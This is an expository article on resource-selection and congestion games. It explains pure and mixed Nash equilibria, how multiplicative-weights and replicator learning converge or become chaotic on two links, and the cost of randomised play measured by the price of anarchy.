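# Pure and Mixed Nash Equilibria When Players Learn to Choose Between Shared Resources

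## Resource-selection games and the learning rules played in them

A resource-selection game is a mathematical model of crowding. Each player picks one resource from a shared list, such as a machine to run a job on or a wireless channel to transmit over, and a resource gets worse for everyone using it as more players pick it. These games belong to a wider family called congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Researchers use them to study road traffic, communication networks and the balancing of work across computers.

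Players who repeatedly choose between shared resources can settle into two kinds of equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, each player keeps to one resource and has no reason to switch. In a mixed equilibrium, players keep choosing at random, with probabilities that none of them has a reason to change. Mixed equilibria tend to be less efficient, because players sometimes choose the same resource while another goes unused. Which kind the players reach depends on how they learn and what they can observe.

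### Players, loads and costs

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games*, define the game by a set of $n$ players, a set of resources, and a cost function for each resource. All players choose a resource simultaneously, and each aims to minimise cost. The load on a resource is the number of players who chose it, and each player on resource $k$ incurs cost $c_k(\ell)$ when its load is $\ell$. Ashlagi and colleagues assume that costs are positive and non-decreasing in the load.

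In a general congestion game, a player may choose several resources at once. In the standard example, a driver chooses a route and bears the delay on every road along it. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) also uses this example. Two routes can share a road, so a driver who switches routes may change the load on several roads and leave it unchanged on others. There can also be far more routes than roads. A trip that passes twenty forks, with two roads to choose from at each, involves only forty roads but more than a million routes, while a player in a resource-selection game with forty resources has forty choices.

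### Pure, strict and mixed equilibrium

Write $n_k$ for the current load on resource $k$. An assignment of one resource to each player is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player gains by moving alone. For a player on resource $a$ this means

$$c_a(n_a) \le c_b(n_b + 1) \quad \text{for every other resource } b,$$

where the $+1$ is there because the mover adds to the load at the new place. If the inequality is strict for every player and every possible move, so that anyone who moves alone ends up worse off, the equilibrium is strict.

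Players may also randomise. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium as a set of independent probability distributions, one per player, such that no player can lower their expected cost by switching to a different distribution. The equilibrium is mixed if at least one player randomises, and symmetric if all players use the same probabilities. A player who randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent between all the resources in the mix, since if one had a lower expected cost, the player would do better to choose it every time. A mixed equilibrium is therefore never strict, since a randomising player could switch to using any one resource from the mix without raising their expected cost, as long as the other players kept their distributions.

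The smallest interesting case has two players and two links, A and B, and the cost of a link equals its load. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) calls it "two balls two bins". If the players take different links, each has a cost of 1, and either would have a cost of 2 after moving alone. There are therefore two strict pure equilibria, one with the first player on A and one with the first player on B. If both players take the same link, each has a cost of 2 and would do better by moving alone.

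For the mixed equilibrium, suppose the rival picks A with probability $q$. The average cost is then $1+q$ for choosing A and $2-q$ for choosing B. These are equal only when $q = 1/2$, and by symmetry the same holds for the other player. The players therefore collide in half of all rounds, and each has an average cost of 1.5. There is no fourth equilibrium, because a player whose rival always picks the same link strictly prefers the other link and so does not mix.

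### Why a pure equilibrium always exists

Many games have no pure equilibrium at all. In matching pennies one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so at every outcome somebody wants to turn their coin over. Rosenthal showed that this cannot happen in a congestion game. His proof rests on a single number attached to every assignment, the potential:

$$\Phi = \sum_{k} \sum_{j=1}^{n_k} c_k(j).$$

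The potential is the sum, over all resources, of each resource's costs at loads 1, 2 and so on up to its current load. For example, if a machine costs each user 2, 5 or 9 when it has one, two or three users, then with three users it contributes $2+5+9=16$ to the potential, although their total cost is 27.

If one of those three users moves to a second machine that has one user and would cost 6 with two, the mover's cost falls from 9 to 6. In the potential, the first machine's sum loses its last term, 9, and the second machine's sum gains a new last term, 6. No other term changes, so the potential also falls by 3. When any player moves from $a$ to $b$, the potential changes by $c_b(n_b+1) - c_a(n_a)$, which is exactly the change in that player's cost. Every improving move therefore lowers the potential, so a sequence of improving moves can never return to an earlier assignment. Since there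 are finitely many assignments, the sequence must stop. It stops at an assignment where nobody can improve by moving alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies to routes, with one term dropped or added for each road the driver leaves or joins.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalized the idea in 1996 by defining potential games, which have a function that changes, whenever one player switches choices, by exactly the change in that player's cost. They proved that finite potential games are exactly the congestion games, up to a relabelling of the choices.

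The potential can differ from the total cost. When the two players share a link, the potential is $1+2=3$ and the total cost is 4; when they use different links, both are 2. If one player leaves a shared link, the cost to the player who stays also falls, but the potential does not count that reduction. An equilibrium can therefore have a higher total cost than necessary, and which equilibrium a run of improving moves reaches depends on where it starts and the order in which players move. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) points out that best-response moves do not select among equilibria and can end at the worst one.

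Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be slow to find. Michou and colleagues recall that finding one in general congestion games is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of local search problems for which researchers expect no fast general method. The task is much easier when each player chooses a single resource. Ashlagi and colleagues let the players enter one at a time, each taking the resource with the lowest cost given the players already in place, and the assignment after the last entry is an equilibrium. This works because if the earlier players are in equilibrium when a newcomer joins resource $r$, none of them gains a reason to move. For players elsewhere, the only change is that $r$ has become less attractive. Players already on $r$ now have the same cost as the newcomer, who found no lower cost at any other resource.

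Both procedures depend on players moving one at a time. If two players on the same link respond to the crowding simultaneously, both switch to the other link, find it just as crowded, and switch back. Either switch alone would have lowered the potential from 3 to 2, but both together leave it at 3. Palaiopanos and colleagues describe this endless switching as the central problem with aggressive learning.

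### Regret and multiplicative weights

Players in a network or market usually adjust their choices independently, without arranging to take turns or knowing what the others want. Researchers model this with a learning rule, which turns what a player has seen so far into probabilities for that player's choices in the next round.

The usual measure of such a rule is regret, which is a player's total cost minus the total cost of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose that over four rounds on the two links the rival plays A, A, B, A and the player plays A, B, B, B. The player's costs are 2, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 6. Always playing B would have cost 5 and always playing A would have cost 7, so the regret is 1. This comparison keeps the rival's moves the same, even though a real rival might have reacted to different play. A rule is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than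 the number of rounds, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Multiplicative weights is the best-known rule of this type. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) surveys a version in which each choice starts with weight 1 and the player picks a choice with probability proportional to its weight. After each round the player multiplies the weight of every choice by $1 - \eta \times \text{cost}$, where the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. In the two-link example, dividing the costs by 2 puts them between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.2$, if the rival picks A in the first round, link A would have cost the player 1 and link B 0.5, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of A drops from 0.5 to $0.8/1.7$, about 0.47. If the rival picks A again, the weights become 0.64 and 0.81, and the probability of A drops to about 0.44.

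Arora and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of costs, the player's total expected cost exceeds that of any fixed choice by at most the step size $\eta$ times the sum of that choice's absolute costs, plus $(\ln N)/\eta$, where $N$ is the number of choices. With two choices, 10,000 rounds and $\eta$ near 0.0083, the bound is about 167, or less than 0.02 per round. The step size must suit the number of rounds, because if it is constant, the first term grows in proportion to that number.

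A close variant multiplies by $(1-\eta)^{\text{cost}}$ instead. In the first round above, it gives factors of 0.8 and 0.894 and again a probability of about 0.47. The two versions are nearly the same for small step sizes but can behave very differently for large ones. As the step size shrinks towards zero, multiplicative weights approaches a smooth motion called the replicator dynamics, $\dot p_k = -p_k (c_k - \bar c)$. The probability $p_k$ of a choice falls when its cost $c_k$ is above the player's average cost $\bar c$ and rises when it is below.

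The update needs full feedback, meaning the cost of every choice, including those the player did not make. Under bandit feedback, a player learns only the cost of the choice made. Route choice also allows semi-bandit feedback, where the driver sees the delay on each road travelled but on no other. When each choice uses only one resource, semi-bandit and bandit feedback are the same. A player who already knows the cost functions can sometimes infer the missing costs. On the two links, for example, a player who has a cost of 2 on A knows that B was empty. The type of feedback matters when the cost functions are unknown or there are many players and resources, because a player then has to keep trying resources that look bad in order to learn about them.

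### Three things "convergence" can mean

Theorems about learning in games often conclude that play converges to an equilibrium, which can mean at least three things. The share of rounds a player has spent on each resource, or the average of the probabilities used, may approach a limit; the probabilities used in each round may settle down; or the choices themselves may stop changing. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, drew these distinctions. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms*, call the first two weak and strong learning, and So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, call them time-averaged and day-to-day (or last-iterate) convergence. Here, "convergence of play" means that the probabilities used in each round settle down.

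Players whose choices have stopped changing have also settled in the other two senses, but the reverse is not always true. For example, two players at the mixed equilibrium of the two links have constant probabilities, yet each keeps changing link in half of all rounds indefinitely.

Averages carry even less information. Suppose the two players alternate, with the first on A and the second on B in odd rounds, and the reverse in even rounds. Each player spends half the rounds on each link, so the average frequencies match the mixed equilibrium exactly, but nobody randomises and the players never collide. Each player's cost is 1 in every round, compared with an expected 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium. Ashlagi and colleagues build such a rotation into their learning algorithm. Once the players know the costs, they rotate through the roles in the best assignment in a fixed cycle, so everyone's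 average cost is equal.

Players can also produce the same averages while colliding in every round, the worst possible outcome. In fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, each player counts the rival's past choices and picks the best reply to those frequencies, which here is the link the rival has used less often. Suppose each player starts with counts of 0.5 for the rival on A and 1 for the rival on B. Both go to A. The counts are now 1.5 and 1, so both go to B, which makes them 1.5 and 2, and both go back to A. They keep colliding while each player's estimate of how often the rival picks A approaches one half. *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (2010) derives this cycle for two radio transmitters that share two channels.

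| What the two players do | Share of rounds each spends on A | Average cost per round | Average cost of staying on A against the same rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | one half | 1 | 1.5 |
| Choose independently at random | one half | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Jump together | one half | 2 | 1.5 |

Each player's own choice frequencies do not distinguish these histories, because the histories differ in how the two players' choices line up. Regret does distinguish them, since it is negative for the players who take turns, about zero for those who randomise, and grows by half a unit per round for the pair who jump together.

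Fudenberg and Kreps built a similar example with two unequal options and payoffs in place of costs. The players earn something only if they choose differently, and both prefer the same option. Under fictitious play, the frequencies of their choices converge to the mixed equilibrium of two thirds and one third, but they choose the same option in every round and earn nothing. One possible reply is that the players' *beliefs* have converged, and that a mixed equilibrium may be just a pair of beliefs that leaves each player indifferent. Fudenberg and Kreps accept this only if the players ignore the pattern, and they doubt that anyone would overlook such an obvious one. They also concede that the example is fragile, because in games with two players and two choices each, perfect matching under fictitious play disappears for almost all payoffs. Their conjecture that larger games contain robust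 examples was unproven.

A no-regret guarantee rules out the pair who jump together, but it does not guarantee Nash equilibrium. If every player's regret per round vanishes, the distribution of their joint choices over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over whole assignments under which no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed choice. The set includes both taking turns and independent coin flips. The equilibrium condition can be very weak. Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret learners that end up playing only strictly dominated strategies, which are choices that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

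Getting the probabilities themselves to converge is harder. Swenson and colleagues alter fictitious play so that a player makes a best reply less and less often and otherwise draws a choice at random from their own past frequencies. If the averages approach an equilibrium, the probabilities then do too. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to turn convergence of the averages into convergence of the probabilities for a large family of games. Michou and colleagues caution that such conversions assume costs depend linearly on the opponents' strategies, which congestion costs need not do.

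Fudenberg and Kreps note that under fictitious play, players who reach a strict equilibrium repeat it forever, because each repetition strengthens the beliefs that led to it. So and Ma report more broadly that, for several classes of learning rule, players who start near an equilibrium converge to it robustly if and only if it is strict. A mixed equilibrium is not strict, because each player is indifferent between the choices in the mix. Fudenberg and Kreps could find nothing in the payoffs alone that would lead a player to exactly the right probabilities.

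## Two players choosing between two equal links

Two players choosing between two equal links reach a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point if they learn by multiplicative weights in small steps. They approach the mixed equilibrium only if they start with exactly the same probabilities and nothing ever makes them differ. With large steps, players with identical probabilities can overshoot the mixed equilibrium and keep jumping back and forth across it.

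### The equations of motion

Let $p$ be the first player's probability of choosing link A and $q$ the second player's. The first player expects a cost of $1+q$ on A and $2-q$ on B, so A costs $2q-1$ more than B. Because the player already uses A with probability $p$, the cost of A exceeds the player's average cost by only $(1-p)(2q-1)$. Substituting this into the replicator dynamics, and doing the same for the second player, gives

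$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

A player's probability of choosing A falls when the rival uses A more than half the time and rises when the rival uses it less. The factor $p(1-p)$ slows the change as a player becomes more certain. One unit of time is about $1/\eta$ rounds of multiplicative weights with step size $\eta$, or about 100 rounds when $\eta = 0.01$.

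The five fixed points are $(1/2, 1/2)$ and the four corners of the square of possible values of $p$ and $q$. The corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are the pure equilibria. At $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, both players are certain to use the same link, and they stay there only because multiplicative weights cannot increase a probability that is exactly zero. Players who start near either of these two corners move away from it.

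### Why the mixed equilibrium is a saddle

To see what happens near the mixed equilibrium, write $p = 1/2 + u$ and $q = 1/2 + v$, with $u$ and $v$ small. Then $p(1-p)$ is close to $1/4$ and $2q-1$ equals $2v$, so the equations become

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{v}{2}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{u}{2}.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference $u-v$ grows at rate $1/2$, and adding them shows that the sum $u+v$ shrinks at rate $1/2$. The system therefore has eigenvalue $+1/2$ in the direction where the players move apart and $-1/2$ in the direction where they move together. This makes the resting point a saddle, meaning that it attracts in one direction and repels in another.

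The potential has the same shape. It is 3 when the players share a link and 2 when they do not, so its expected value is $2.5 + 2uv$. From the mixed equilibrium, the expected potential rises if both players shift towards the same link and falls if they shift towards different links. It does not change if only one player shifts, which is why neither has a reason to shift alone. Piliouras and colleagues prove that mixed equilibria are saddles of the expected potential in all potential games, apart from degenerate cases.

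### From 0.51 and 0.49 to a pure equilibrium

Suppose the first player starts with $p = 0.51$ and the second with $q = 0.49$. The two probabilities add up to 1 along this path, so the gap $z = p - q$ determines both. The gap satisfies $dz/dt = z(1-z^2)/2$. Solving this equation exactly shows that $z^2/(1-z^2)$ grows by a factor of $e$ in each unit of time.

| Time | $p$ | $q$ | Chance that the players collide |
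|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.573 | 0.427 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.686 | 0.314 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.869 | 0.131 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

With $\eta = 0.01$, for about the first 400 rounds the players collide almost as often as they would if each chose a link by flipping a fair coin. Most of their separation onto different links happens in the next 600 rounds, so someone who watched only the first 400 could easily conclude that they had settled on the mixed equilibrium.

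Other starting points lead to the same kind of outcome. This follows from the log-odds of A, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at $p = 1/2$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The first player's log-odds change at rate $-(2q-1)$ and the second player's at rate $-(2p-1)$, so the first minus the second changes at rate $2(p-q)$. If $p$ starts above $q$, this difference keeps growing, and the first player ends up on A and the second on B. If $q$ starts above $p$, the reverse happens. The line $p = q$ therefore divides the square into two halves, one leading to each pure equilibrium.

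A player's probability of choosing A can fall before it rises. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, so both players favour A and both begin to use it less. The ratio of $p(1-p)$ to $q(1-q)$ stays constant along any path, here at 0.5625, so $p$ is about 0.83 when $q$ has fallen to 0.5. After that, the second player uses B more often than A, so A is the better link for the first player and $p$ rises towards 1.

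Panageas and Piliouras (2014) derive constants of this kind for coordination games, in which players gain by matching, and use them to predict which equilibrium a given start leads to. The two-link game becomes a coordination game if we swap the links' names for one player. To evaluate a game, their paper, *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, proposes weighting each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. In the two-link game, each pure equilibrium has weight one half and the mixed equilibrium has weight zero, so the expected long-run cost from a random start is the lowest possible, 1 per player.

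### Players who start the same

If $p = q$, the two equations are identical, so the players stay equal. Both follow $dp/dt = -p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which takes $p$ to $1/2$ from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. If both start at 0.9, they reach about 0.72 after two units of time, 0.59 after four and 0.53 after six.

If two players each choose A independently with the same probability $p$, they collide with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is lowest at the mixed equilibrium, $p = 1/2$. Some algorithms deliberately keep players identical, and the mixed equilibrium is a sensible goal for them. For independent learners, however, small differences between the players' probabilities $p$ and $q$ grow. Near the mixed equilibrium, a difference of one in a million grows to 0.1 in about 23 units of time, or 2,300 rounds with $\eta = 0.01$.

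A difference in learning speed is enough to separate two players who start with the same probabilities. Suppose both start at 0.9 and the second player takes steps twice as large. That player leaves the crowded link faster, so $q$ drops below $p$, and the second player ends on B and the first on A. The starting points that lead to the mixed equilibrium now lie on a different curve through $(1/2, 1/2)$, and players who start equal are on it only if both start at exactly $1/2$.

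Randomness also separates the players. In the equations, each player responds to the rival's probability, but a real player usually sees only which link the rival took. Suppose a player uses the exponential version of multiplicative weights, which multiplies each link's weight by $e^{-r \times \text{cost}}$, where the learning rate $r$ is $\ln\frac{1}{1-\eta}$. If the rival took A, A would have cost the player 2 and B would have cost 1, so the player's log-odds of A fall by $r$; if the rival took B, they rise by $r$.

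When both players pick the same link, their log-odds therefore move together. When they pick different links, each becomes more likely to choose their own link again. With $r = 0.1$, one such round moves their probabilities of choosing A from 0.5 each to about 0.525 and 0.475. In the next round, their choices widen the gap with probability 0.276 and narrow it with probability 0.226. The difference between these probabilities grows with the gap, so a chance difference in the first few rounds tends to grow. Either player is equally likely to end up on A, with the other on B.

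### Large steps and overshooting

The replicator equations describe very small steps. To see what large ones do, suppose again that the players respond to each other's probabilities and start equal. Under the exponential update, their common probability changes in each round to

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{r(2p-1)}}.$$

In terms of log-odds, each round subtracts $r(2p-1)$. Near $p = 1/2$ the log-odds are about $4u$ and the amount subtracted is $2ru$, so

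$$u' = \left(1 - \frac{r}{2}\right)u.$$

When $r$ is below 2, the deviation shrinks without changing sign. Between 2 and 4, the players overshoot the mixed equilibrium in every round but end up closer to it each time. Above 4, they end up further away each time, and even identical players no longer converge to the mixed equilibrium. A rate of 4 is very high, because a cost difference of 1 then changes the odds by a factor of about 55 in a single round.

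*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same map as a model of a large crowd splitting between two roads. Its theorem for equal roads, converted to the units used here, confirms that every starting point strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the even split when $r$ is at most 4. When $r$ is above 4, all but countably many starting points lead to a cycle that repeats every two rounds.

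With $r = 5$, two players who both start at 0.6 move to about 0.36, 0.70, 0.24, 0.81 and 0.16, and eventually alternate between about 0.145 and 0.855. They collide in about 75% of rounds, and their average cost is 1.75, compared with 1.5 at the mixed equilibrium. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that this cycle exists at exactly this rate. In their version, the costs are half the load and each weight is multiplied by $e^{-10 \times \text{cost}}$, which gives the same map.

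Their cycle attracts almost every starting point where the players have equal probabilities. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) also studies two players and two links, and it places the cycles and chaos on the line $p = q$. Palaiopanos and colleagues acknowledged that all their examples needed the players to start with equal probabilities, and left open whether other starting points could produce such behaviour, possibly in larger games.

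Two players with the same learning rate $r$ on two equal links end up on different links, whatever the size of $r$, unless they start with the same probability of choosing link A. If these probabilities are $p$ and $q$ in a given round, the gap between the players' log-odds grows by $2r(p-q)$ in that round. Both players' log-odds stay bounded as long as the gap does, so the gap cannot level off and eventually exceeds any single step. One player's probability of A then ends up above one half and the other's below it, and from that round on each player's move reinforces the other's.

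At $r = 5$ this happens quickly. Near the two-round cycle, the gap in log-odds grows by a factor of about 2.2 each round, so a gap of one millionth reaches about 1 after 17 rounds. Two independent learners would therefore be unlikely to stay in the cycle for long.

### The linear update converges and the exponential one may not

For the linear update, which uses the factor $1 - \eta \times \text{cost}$, Palaiopanos and colleagues prove convergence in every congestion game, for any number of players. Each player's step size must be constant and small enough to keep this factor positive, but step sizes may differ between players. Players who start with a positive probability on every choice converge to a Nash equilibrium if the points that the update leaves unchanged are isolated, as they are on the two links. This equilibrium can be mixed, as it is for identical players on the two links.

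The proof shows that the expected potential falls in every round until the players reach a resting point, even when everyone moves at once. It uses an inequality that Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published in 1967 about polynomials with no negative coefficients whose variables are probabilities. If each probability is multiplied by the polynomial's slope with respect to it, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1, the polynomial's value rises unless the probabilities stay the same. Palaiopanos and colleagues construct such a polynomial by subtracting the expected potential from a constant, so the potential falls whenever the polynomial rises. They show that the linear update is exactly this multiplication and rescaling, but the exponential update does not have this form.

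Costs in the two-link game go up to 2, so the linear update requires $\eta < 1/2$. Near the mixed equilibrium, it behaves like an exponential update with rate $\eta/(1 - 1.5\eta)$, which stays below 2 for every permitted $\eta$. Identical players who use the linear update therefore approach the mixed equilibrium without overshooting. The exponential update's rate has no such upper limit.

When the two links have different costs, identical players who take large exponential steps can behave chaotically. In an example from Palaiopanos and colleagues, link A's cost is a quarter of its load, and link B's cost is 1.4 times A's at the same load. At the mixed equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 0.75. With a learning rate of $1 - e^{-40}$, two players who start with the same probabilities can follow a three-round cycle, in which their probability of choosing A goes from about 0.42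 to 0.9995 to 0.83 and back to 0.42.

In 1975, Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke published a proof that a continuous map of an interval to itself with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length. Such a map also has an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. Researchers call this Li–Yorke chaos. The three values in the game's cycle average 0.75, the equilibrium probability. Chotibut and colleagues prove that every cycle and every path of the map that starts strictly between 0 and 1 has this same average, so the average probability of A doesn't show whether play has settled at the equilibrium.

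Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three learning rules that all turn into the replicator dynamics as their steps shrink to zero. They apply each to a large population that plays a two-choice congestion game in randomly matched pairs:

- A model of biological reproduction, mathematically equivalent to the linear update, converges at any step size.
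- A model in which people imitate others who are doing better can converge, lose stability or become chaotic, depending on the equilibrium and the step size.
- The exponential update always loses stability when its steps are large enough. It also becomes chaotic unless the equilibrium is symmetric.

The replicator equations are thus a reliable guide to the exponential update only when steps are small enough.

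### Very many small players

Equal starting points are a special case for two players, but large crowds with unequal starting points can oscillate for much longer than two players can. Let $n$ players share the two links, with cost still equal to load. If all of them choose A with probability $p$, each player expects A to cost $(n-1)(2p-1)$ more than B, so the crowd follows the two-player map with $r(n-1)$ in place of $r$. The crowd overshoots the even split and moves away from it once the learning rate $r$ exceeds $4/(n-1)$, which is 0.004 for 1,001 players.

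The gap between two players' log-odds still grows by only $2r(p_i - p_j)$ per round, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their probabilities of A. With 1,001 players and $r = 0.005$, the crowd swings between about 14% and 86% on A, as two players do at $r = 5$. Near this cycle, the gap grows by only about 0.12% per round in the crowd, compared with a factor of 2.2 for the pair, so the effect that quickly splits two players onto different links is very weak in a crowd. Sampling noise also largely averages out, since the share of 1,001 players who pick A in a given round typically differs from its expected value by only about one percentage point.

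Chotibut and colleagues study the limiting case of infinitely many players, each too small to affect the load. They hold the learning rate fixed and increase the total traffic. When the two roads' costs per unit of load add up to 1, the equilibrium loses stability once total traffic times $\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$ exceeds $2/(b(1-b))$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the first road's equilibrium share of traffic. Equal roads then produce a two-round cycle, while unequal roads always produce chaos at high enough traffic. The average cost relative to the optimum is 1 plus the variance of the first road's share divided by $b(1-b)$, so on equal roads it can approach, but not exceed, twice the optimum.

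Piliouras and colleagues extend the analysis to costs that rise more steeply. They assume two identical links, each with a cost equal to its load raised to a power $d \ge 1$, and a continuum of players of total size $N$. All players use the exponential update with the same fixed learning rate, see the costs of both links and update simultaneously. The behaviour depends on a single effective rate, $a = N^d \ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$.

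The even split is locally stable when $a$ is below $2^{d+1}/d$, so players who start close enough to it return to it. Above that threshold, almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle in which a majority jumps from one link to the other and back. As $a$ grows, this majority comes to include almost everyone. Each player in it has a cost of nearly $N^d$, compared with $(N/2)^d$ at the even split, so the average cost approaches $2^d$ times the optimum.

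The factor of $2^d$ is a limit, but with steep costs the cycle comes close to it just above the threshold. For $d = 4$, the threshold is $a = 8$ and the limit is 16 times the optimal cost. Solving their equation for the cycle there gives about 97% of the players on the same link in each round, at about 14 times the optimal cost. For $d = 4$, the equation also has solutions below the threshold, starting when $a$ is about 6.7. Between 6.7 and 8, a crowd that starts near the even split settles, while one that starts far from it can oscillate. For $d$ up to 3, cycles appear only above the threshold, and they start small.

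How worrying this is depends on how players scale their learning to the size of the costs. If they divide costs by the largest possible one, $N^d$, the effective rate is $\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$. Even for linear costs, this exceeds the threshold only when $\epsilon$ is above 0.98. Typical learning rates are far lower, so players who normalise costs this way would converge.

Piliouras and colleagues accept that such rates exist but doubt that independent players would find them, because finding them requires knowing the total number of players and the exact shape of the costs. Normalising also makes learning slow when costs are steep. With $d = 10$ and $a = 0.1$, a deviation from the even split shrinks by only about 0.1% per round.

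Lowering the learning rate over time can make the even split stable, but this can take many rounds. If 10,000 players on two links with cost equal to load use a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, the even split remains unstable for roughly the first 6 million rounds. Chotibut and colleagues point out that the instability can last forever if the population grows as the rate falls.

Like multiplicative weights, gradient descent can be unstable. It shifts players in proportion to the cost difference, and Piliouras and colleagues construct a pair of unequal links on which it becomes chaotic. With a step size of 1, the share of players on the first link can go from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and back to 0.1.

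*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that complex behaviour can persist when players have different learning rates or adjust them over time, but that discounting old experience can prevent chaos under certain conditions. Even chaotic play may have predictable statistics. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) looks for distributions that describe how often each possible split of a crowd between the links occurs in the long run, and concludes that this two-link model can show every kind of behaviour possible in a one-dimensional system.

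## Many tasks on identical machines: what randomised play costs

Two players who choose between two equal links at random each have an average cost of 1.5 per round instead of 1. With more tasks and machines, the extra cost per task stays below one unit, and it matters less when there are more tasks per machine. If there are as many tasks as machines, random choice nearly doubles the average cost and leaves about a third of the machines idle. With a hundred tasks per machine, it adds less than 1% to the average cost. Randomness can also help tasks reach a balanced assignment, if it stops once they get there.

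### Balanced and random assignments

Let $n$ tasks each choose one of $m$ identical machines, with each task's cost equal to the load on its machine. A task gains by moving to another machine if and only if that machine has at least two fewer tasks. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the assignments in which no two loads differ by more than one. If $n$ is a multiple of $m$, each pure equilibrium puts $n/m$ tasks on every machine and is strict.

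Now let every task choose each machine with probability $1/m$, independently of the rest. A task always adds 1 to its own load, and each of the other $n-1$ tasks joins it with probability $1/m$, so its expected cost is

$$1 + \frac{n-1}{m}.$$

A task's expected cost is the same whichever machine it picks, so no task gains by changing its probabilities, and random choice is a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues show that it is the only equilibrium in which every task uses every machine. The expected cost exceeds the balanced cost, $n/m$, by $1-1/m$.

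A machine is idle if all $n$ tasks choose other machines, which happens with probability $(1-1/m)^n$. A task picks the same machine in two consecutive rounds with probability $1/m$, so it moves with probability $1-1/m$.

For ten tasks on ten machines, the balanced assignment gives each task its own machine at a cost of 1. When each task picks a machine at random, its expected cost is 1.9, about 35% of the machines are idle on average, and each task has a 90% chance of moving between rounds. All ten machines are in use in only about one round in 2,800, although more than 3.6 million assignments would use them all.

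Other equilibria lie between these two. Eight of the ten tasks could each keep a machine while the last two each choose between the remaining two machines with equal probability. Those two would each have an expected cost of 1.5, and the expected total would be 11, compared with 10 for the balanced assignment and 19 for fully random choice. Randomising may not raise the total cost when the tasks don't divide evenly among the machines. With three tasks and two machines, two tasks can keep separate machines while the third chooses between them with any probabilities, and the total cost is always 5.

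### The load on the busiest machine

The average cost does not show how uneven random assignments are. With ten tasks on ten machines, the busiest machine holds 2.75 tasks on average, and at least three in 60% of rounds.

This worst load grows as the numbers of tasks and machines increase together. If a million tasks choose at random among a million machines, the average number of machines with exactly $k$ tasks is about $1{,}000{,}000/(e \cdot k!)$. On average, about nine machines have eight tasks, one has nine and 0.1 have ten, so the busiest machine usually has eight or nine.

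With $m$ tasks on $m$ machines, the worst load under randomised play is roughly the value of $k$ at which $k!$ overtakes $m$. Since $\ln(k!)$ is roughly $k \ln k$, this value grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$. It grows slowly, reaching only five or six for a thousand machines, but without limit. In the balanced assignment the worst load remains 1.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this ratio in *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper) to measure what a system loses when nobody coordinates its users. They define the system's cost as the expected load on the busiest machine and allow tasks of different sizes.

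With two machines, they prove that the price of anarchy is exactly 3/2, whatever the number and sizes of the tasks. Two tasks of size 1 choosing at random reach this ratio, because half the time they pick the same machine and the maximum load is 2 instead of 1. With $m$ machines, $m$ equal tasks choosing at random give a ratio of at least order $\log m/\log\log m$. Later researchers proved that no equilibrium on identical machines exceeds this order.

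Pure equilibria do much better. If all tasks are the same size, every pure equilibrium is balanced and the ratio is 1. If tasks differ in size, a pure equilibrium can be worse than the best assignment. For example, if two tasks of size 2 share one machine and two of size 1 share another, the loads are 4 and 2. A large task that moved would still face a load of 4, so this is an equilibrium, but placing one task of each size on each machine would reduce the maximum load to 3.

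Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou show that, in any equilibrium, the expected load on a task's machine is at most $2 - 1/m$ times the optimal worst load. In equilibrium, this expected load is at most the average of the expected loads the task would have on each machine. That average equals the mean load per machine plus $1 - 1/m$ times the task's own size. The mean load and the task's size are each at most the optimal worst load, which gives the bound.

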